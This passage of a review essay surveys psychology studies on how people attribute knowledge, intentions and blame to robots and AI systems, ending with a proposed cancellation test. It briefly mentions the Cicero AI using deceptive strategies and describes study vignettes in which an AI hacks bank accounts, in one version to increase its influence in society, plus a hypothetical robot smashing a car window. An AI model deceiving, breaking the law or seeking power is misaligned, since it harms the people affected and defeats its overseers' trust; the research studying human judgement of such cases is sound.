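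The moral ratings were higher than the others and followed a different order. Cicero ranked first for agency but relatively low for moral agency, even though it was described as using deceptive strategies. The car's high score may reflect the harm a car can do more than anything people think it wants. Someone asked how wrong it would be for a car to harm a person could easily judge how terrible the accident would be instead.

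### What people think a machine in a story knows and wants

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, got a very different result with a story. Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that Jarvis is an employee, some that Jarvis Ltd. is a subcontractor, and some that Jarvis is a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does. Each of the 513 Americans in the analysis read one of the twelve versions.

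When the story stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants agreed that he knew, and on the whole they agreed about as strongly for the robot as for the employee and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean this only loosely, so they asked participants to rate four statements on one screen, saying that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information, and that he was aware. If participants had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" for it, but they didn't. However, they had already read that Jarvis knew, so some may just have been repeating it.

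Participants also rated how far they agreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater. Again, the ratings didn't reliably differ between the employee, the company and the robot. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average rating was below the midpoint in every version, and people can disagree with the statement for different reasons. One reader may think the employee only wanted a bigger harvest, while another may think the robot has never wanted anything.

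In the same ratings, participants were more inclined to think Jarvis wanted the pollution if he knew about it, and this effect didn't reliably depend on what kind of agent he was. Participants who believed that robots can't want anything would have had no reason to answer differently depending on what the robot knew.

### How both results can be true

Ladak and colleagues asked participants to rate kinds of things, so they could compare the machines with rocks and human beings. Stuart and Kneer's participants read about one individual and had nothing to compare him with. They also read that the robot makes his own decisions, and anyone who rejected this would have had trouble answering the questions. Stuart and Kneer mention Schmetkamp's proposal that people understand artificial agents much as they understand fictional characters, whose beliefs readers can describe in detail without thinking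 that the characters exist. People also judge human beings in general differently from particular individuals, since what they say about human nature only weakly predicts where they see someone's true self.

The dates of the studies matter too. In 2021 a robot that ran a farm by itself was hypothetical for nearly everyone, and Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants may have imagined something very futuristic. Ladak and colleagues, by contrast, named products that many of their participants had used.

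Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, showed 129 people a short animation in which either a human or a robot attacks or helps an elderly man. On seven-point scales, participants rated the robot almost as high as the human on agency (4.35 versus 4.50) but much lower on capacity for experience (2.91 versus 5.32). The experience score averaged seven items, including desire, emotions, pleasure, hunger and fear. So people who see a robot act may accept that it plans what it does and still doubt that it wants anything, although the score doesn't isolate desire.

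People also differ in how willing they are to attribute intentions to robots. *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) describes research in which people whose work involves understanding other minds, such as psychotherapists, attributed intentions to robots more often than roboticists did.

### How much a machine's intentions matter

Even when people attribute intentions to a machine, they give those intentions less weight than a person's. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) gave 625 British adults nine short stories about a character called Alice. In one, she digs up a grave without noticing it, and in another she gives women lower raises than men. Participants read either that Alice is human or one of four descriptions of her as a machine. They then rated how intentional, harmful and wrong each action was.

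Zhang and colleagues then estimated how wrongness depends on the other two ratings, with all three rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

human: wrongness = 0.16 + 0.37 × intention + 0.20 × harm + 0.23 × intention × harm

machine: wrongness = 0.20 + 0.22 × intention + 0.33 × harm + 0.16 × intention × harm

For an action of middling harm (0.5), a change from completely accidental to completely intentional raises the wrongness by about 0.49 if Alice is human and about 0.30 if she is a machine. Harm matters more for the machine at every level of intention.

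The difference shrank when the description gave the machine more agency, such as the ability to plan, but not when it made the machine more able to feel. Apparently a machine doesn't need feelings for people to care about its intentions. But the same participants gave all three ratings, so people who already thought an action was wrong may have called it intentional for that reason.

People care less about a robot's intentions than a person's, which makes it harder to detect a default assumption about machines. Researchers detected the assumption about Jack mainly through its effect on blame and praise. People could make the same assumption about a robot and still blame it just as much.

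### Free cookies from a robot

Lebrun and colleagues asked more directly whether people think a machine means well. Earlier research by Vonasch and others had found that people become suspicious of overly generous offers. They expect others to act in their own interest, and when someone doesn't and gives no good reason, they imagine a hidden drawback. For example, they may refuse a cookie if the person offering it also wants to pay them to eat it, perhaps because they think it is poisoned.

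In the new study, either a young man or a small humanoid robot called Nao offered people a cookie, with or without $2 for eating it. Both said they had been eating with friends and had some cookies left over. The analysis included 466 Americans who saw a picture online and imagined the encounter, and 224 people, nearly all of them students, who met the man or the robot at a university in New Zealand. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from a nearby table.

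Only the online participants rated the agent's intentions. The table shows their average agreement, on seven-point scales, that the agent had good intentions and that it had hidden reasons. The acceptance rates are calculated from the published regression.

| Offer | Accepted | Good intentions | Hidden reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, cookie | 26% | 5.12 | 3.32 |
| Man, cookie and $2 | 12% | 3.25 | 5.08 |
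| Robot, cookie | 53% | 5.15 | 2.84 |
| Robot, cookie and $2 | 40% | 4.37 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the man and the robot about equally well when each offered only a cookie. When each also offered to pay, both ratings fell, but the man's fell much more, so participants judged the robot's intentions to be clearly better than the man's (d = 0.78).

One possible reason is that people don't expect a robot to look after its own interests. A robot has no use for cookies or money, so it gives up nothing by handing them out, and people have less reason to suspect a hidden motive. Participants may also have been thinking about whoever sent the robot. The statement "The robot had good intentions" doesn't separate the robot's motives from the sender's, and a promotional stunt is an obvious innocent explanation for a robot that pays people to eat cookies.

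People accepted the plain cookie twice as often from the robot as from the man, but rated their intentions almost identically, so good intentions can't explain the difference. The written explanations suggest a simpler reason, which is that people apply the rule against taking food from strangers less often to a robot. Of the 117 people who considered the man's plain cookie, 69 mentioned not taking food from strangers, compared with 24 of the 113 who considered the robot's.

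The robot's advantage disappeared when people met it. Face to face, 65% accepted the man's cookie and 61% accepted the robot's. When the offer included money, the figures fell to 24% and 30%. Neither difference was reliable. About as many people voiced suspicions about the robot's paid offer (28 of 60) as about the man's (22 of 54). The people who dealt with the robot were also more self-selected, since 388 people noticed it and walked on, compared with 17 for the man. People may therefore think better of an imaginary robot than of one that is talking to them.

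The study resembles a cancellation test because it adds something that could make people give up a favourable assumption. But an unexplained $2 is only a hint of a bad motive. Offering someone a cookie is also friendly, so the high ratings for the plain offer could reflect an inference from the gesture rather than a default assumption.

### Robots that attack and robots that help

Swiderska and Küster tested whether people see more or less of a mind in a robot that harms someone. According to moral typecasting theory, people see anyone who does something morally significant, good or bad, as highly capable of planning and acting. Research on dehumanisation suggests instead that people deny wrongdoers some mental capacities. Swiderska and Küster's animations showed an agent either kicking an elderly man in the back or running to him as he starts to fall and kneeling beside him.

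The animations supported the second prediction. Participants attributed less agency, experience and consciousness to the attacker than to the helper, and the size of the difference didn't reliably depend on whether the agent was a robot or a human.

The drop in agency ratings doesn't necessarily mean that participants thought the attacker was less able to plan. The agency scale also included questions about whether the agent understands right from wrong and understands others. Participants who had just watched a robot kick an old man had an obvious reason to answer no to both.

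An earlier experiment used pictures and included a robot that does nothing as the man is about to fall. On the seven-point experience scale, the 112 participants gave the helpful robot 3.39, the robot attacking with a club 2.67 and the unresponsive robot 2.42. Swiderska and Küster conclude that people deny mental states to harmful robots, but the attacker scored no lower than the robot that did nothing. In this experiment, participants seem to have attributed more mind to the helpful robot rather than less to the harmful one. If people assumed by default that a robot is kind, they might have rated the unresponsive robot more like the helper. However, the differences between the three robots were only marginally reliable overall (p = .07), and a care robot that lets a man fall isn't really neutral.

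People rated the attack as more intentional when they watched it than when they read about it. In the animations, they gave it 6.30 out of 7 for intentionality, whether a human or a robot carried it out. In another experiment, 125 people read about a care robot that either attacks an old man who has tripped or fails to support him. They rated the attack only 2.86, not reliably higher than the 2.40 for failing to support him. Readers may have taken the attack for a malfunction, which is harder to do when watching the robot run up and kick someone.

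### How users' own choices affect their view of a robot

People who work with a machine may judge its motives by how things turned out for them. Gurney and colleagues looked for this in data from two earlier studies, in which people worked online with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for danger and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game.

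The robot's recommendations followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version got the same advice. Their results differed only because of their own choices. Afterwards they rated statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare", adapted from a questionnaire about trust in managers.

People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent. In the study with 24 buildings and 199 people, each additional correct choice went with a rating 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the study with 45 buildings and 159 people, the difference was 0.10 points. Both estimates control for which robot people worked with and how often they followed its advice. Gurney and colleagues argue that people were using irrelevant information, such as how they felt about their own performance.

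The published coefficients suggest a more specific explanation. In the larger set of buildings, they were 4.522 for the share of correct choices and −5.211 for the share of recommendations followed. Someone who follows a correct recommendation instead of ignoring it increases both shares by 1/45. Someone who follows a wrong one lowers the first share and increases the second. The predicted changes in perceived benevolence are therefore:

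following a correct recommendation: (4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.02

following a wrong recommendation: (−4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.22

In that study, people apparently thought worse of the robot almost only when they had followed its bad advice. The same calculation for the other study gives +0.08 and −0.17, although the coefficient for following advice there was indistinguishable from zero. So people may have been blaming the robot for the consequences of its bad advice rather than letting their general mood affect their answers. They were still treating luck as evidence of the robot's motives, because the robot was just as caring or uncaring toward people who ignored the same bad advice.

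The result is a correlation, and Gurney and colleagues point out that asking people whether a robot is benevolent may prompt them to think of it as capable of benevolence. Without the questionnaire, some participants might never have thought about the robot's motives.

### An AI that robs banks

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge an AI system that breaks the law. In their basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants blamed the AI more than the user (78 versus 45 on a scale from 0 to 100). In 26% of their written explanations, participants mentioned intent or whether the agent could have foreseen the result, so some of them thought about the AI's state of mind without being asked about its motives.

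A second study varied who made the decisions, with a little over fifty people reading each version.

| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both, to increase its influence in society | 73 | 49 |

The last two versions come close to a test of assumed motives. In the second, the AI pursues a harmless goal the user gave it, and in the third, it wants power. If readers of the second version had assumed that the AI meant well, and if its motives mattered to them, they should have blamed it less than readers of the third did. The average ratings were almost the same. If the ratings varied about as much as in the first study, the margin of error for this comparison is roughly nine points either way, so the AI's motive is unlikely to have had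 a large effect but may have had a small one.

Readers may have cared only about the hacking, or they may have suspected the AI of bad motives in both versions. They may also have had no favourable assumption left to remove. According to Pizarro and colleagues, people stop assuming good second-order desires when someone does wrong deliberately, and the AI chooses to hack the accounts in both versions. The third version also removes the user's request, so it changes more than the motive.

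In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. A human who was asked only to make money and chose to hack bank accounts received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI in the same position. When the instructions specified the hacking, the human received 87 points and the AI 47. Explicit instructions to hack lowered blame by about 26 points for the AI but only about 7 for the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer than an AI to refuse.

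### A robot damages a car

No one seems to have run a cancellation test on an artificial agent, or tested whether people attribute second-order desires or a true self to one. The three explanations of how people judge Jack can still be applied to a machine, but the predictions that follow are extrapolations and do not appear in the research behind those explanations.

A hypothetical delivery robot breaks the window of a car blocking its path as it forces its way past. In the calm version, it has calculated that this will save time. In the impulsive version, its drive to deliver on time overwhelms the rules that normally restrain it.

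If people excuse Jack because they assume he would rather not have his temper, they will excuse the impulsive robot only if they think it has a similar wish. Someone who thinks the robot, like Frankfurt's wanton, has no opinion of its own drives has no reason to blame it less than the calm robot. How much blame the two robots will get is harder to predict. Both should get full blame if people reduce blame only when they think the agent rejects the impulse, but less if people give full blame only when they think the agent approves of it.

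The good-true-self view makes no prediction about robots if the assumption applies only to human beings. But the assumption could extend to machines if it comes from a general habit of finding essences good, as the experiments on physics papers and rock bands suggest. A delivery robot exists to bring people things they need, so readers might feel that breaking windows isn't part of its essence, whether it did so calmly or impulsively, and blame it less in both versions. But a good delivery robot is punctual and careful, not kind, and it is unclear whether a departure from that sort of goodness would affect blame at all.

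Like the gang of extortionists, a robot that thieves built to break into cars would show whether people look for a thing's purpose or for what they approve of.

On the benefit-of-the-doubt view, people look for a cause outside the agent's agency, and a robot's programming is an obvious one. Like Tom's racist upbringing, it was in place before the robot did anything, but it might account for everything the robot does, whereas an upbringing only influences what someone does. If readers accept programming as an excuse, they can excuse the calm robot as well as the impulsive one, so they should blame both less than a person who did the same thing.

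| | Calm robot | Impulsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order desires matter, and the robot has none | no excuse | no excuse |
| The robot's essence is its good purpose | the damage seems foreign to it | the damage seems foreign to it |
| People give the benefit of the doubt | its programming may excuse it | its programming may excuse it |

The existing evidence about blame fits the last row best, but not perfectly. People blamed the AI that chose to hack bank accounts less than a human who made the same choice. They also blamed Jarvis the robot less than Jarvis the employee in three of the four situations, and the difference was clear in both situations where people fell ill. Oddly, when Jarvis knew about the pollution, they blamed the robot less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really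 responsible.

Another of Carro and Lagnado's studies had a contrasting result. They added the company that had developed the AI, and in one version it had failed to run security tests that could have revealed the problem. This gave readers an outside cause for the AI's behaviour, but their judgements of the AI hardly changed, and they judged the user less harshly instead. Perhaps they had already taken the programming into account before the developer was mentioned. Or perhaps they excuse a machine for following a direct order, but not for a flaw in how it was built. People may also give machines lower ratings simply because blaming a machine seems a little pointless, in which case we can't learn anything about excuses from the ratings.

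### What a cancellation test on a machine would need

A cancellation test with the same three versions as Jack's story could separate the first explanation from the other two. One group would read only that the impulsive robot broke the window. A second would also read that the robot classifies its drive to deliver on time as a flaw it would be better without, and a third that the robot classifies the drive as one of its strengths. If the robot's attitude doesn't matter to readers, all three groups should blame the robot equally.

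The added sentence could mislead readers in ways that a sentence about Jack would not. If the robot had told its engineers about the flaw, readers might blame the engineers for ignoring the warning. If it had reported the flaw only after the accident, that would suggest regret. The story could avoid both problems by putting the classification in an unread internal log from before the accident.

The test would also need more participants than one about a person. Zhang and colleagues estimated that when the harm was moderate, intention affected the perceived wrongness of a machine's action about 61% as much as a human's. If the robot's attitude to its own drive matters less in the same proportion, the differences between the groups will also be about 61% as large. Measuring the default as precisely as 45 readers per version did for Jack's story would then take about 120 readers per version.

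The researchers should also ask readers what they think the robot wants, and let them answer that it has no wishes of this kind. On the scale Pizarro and colleagues used, a reader who thinks the robot is indifferent to its drive would choose the midpoint, but so might a reader who thinks it can't care either way.
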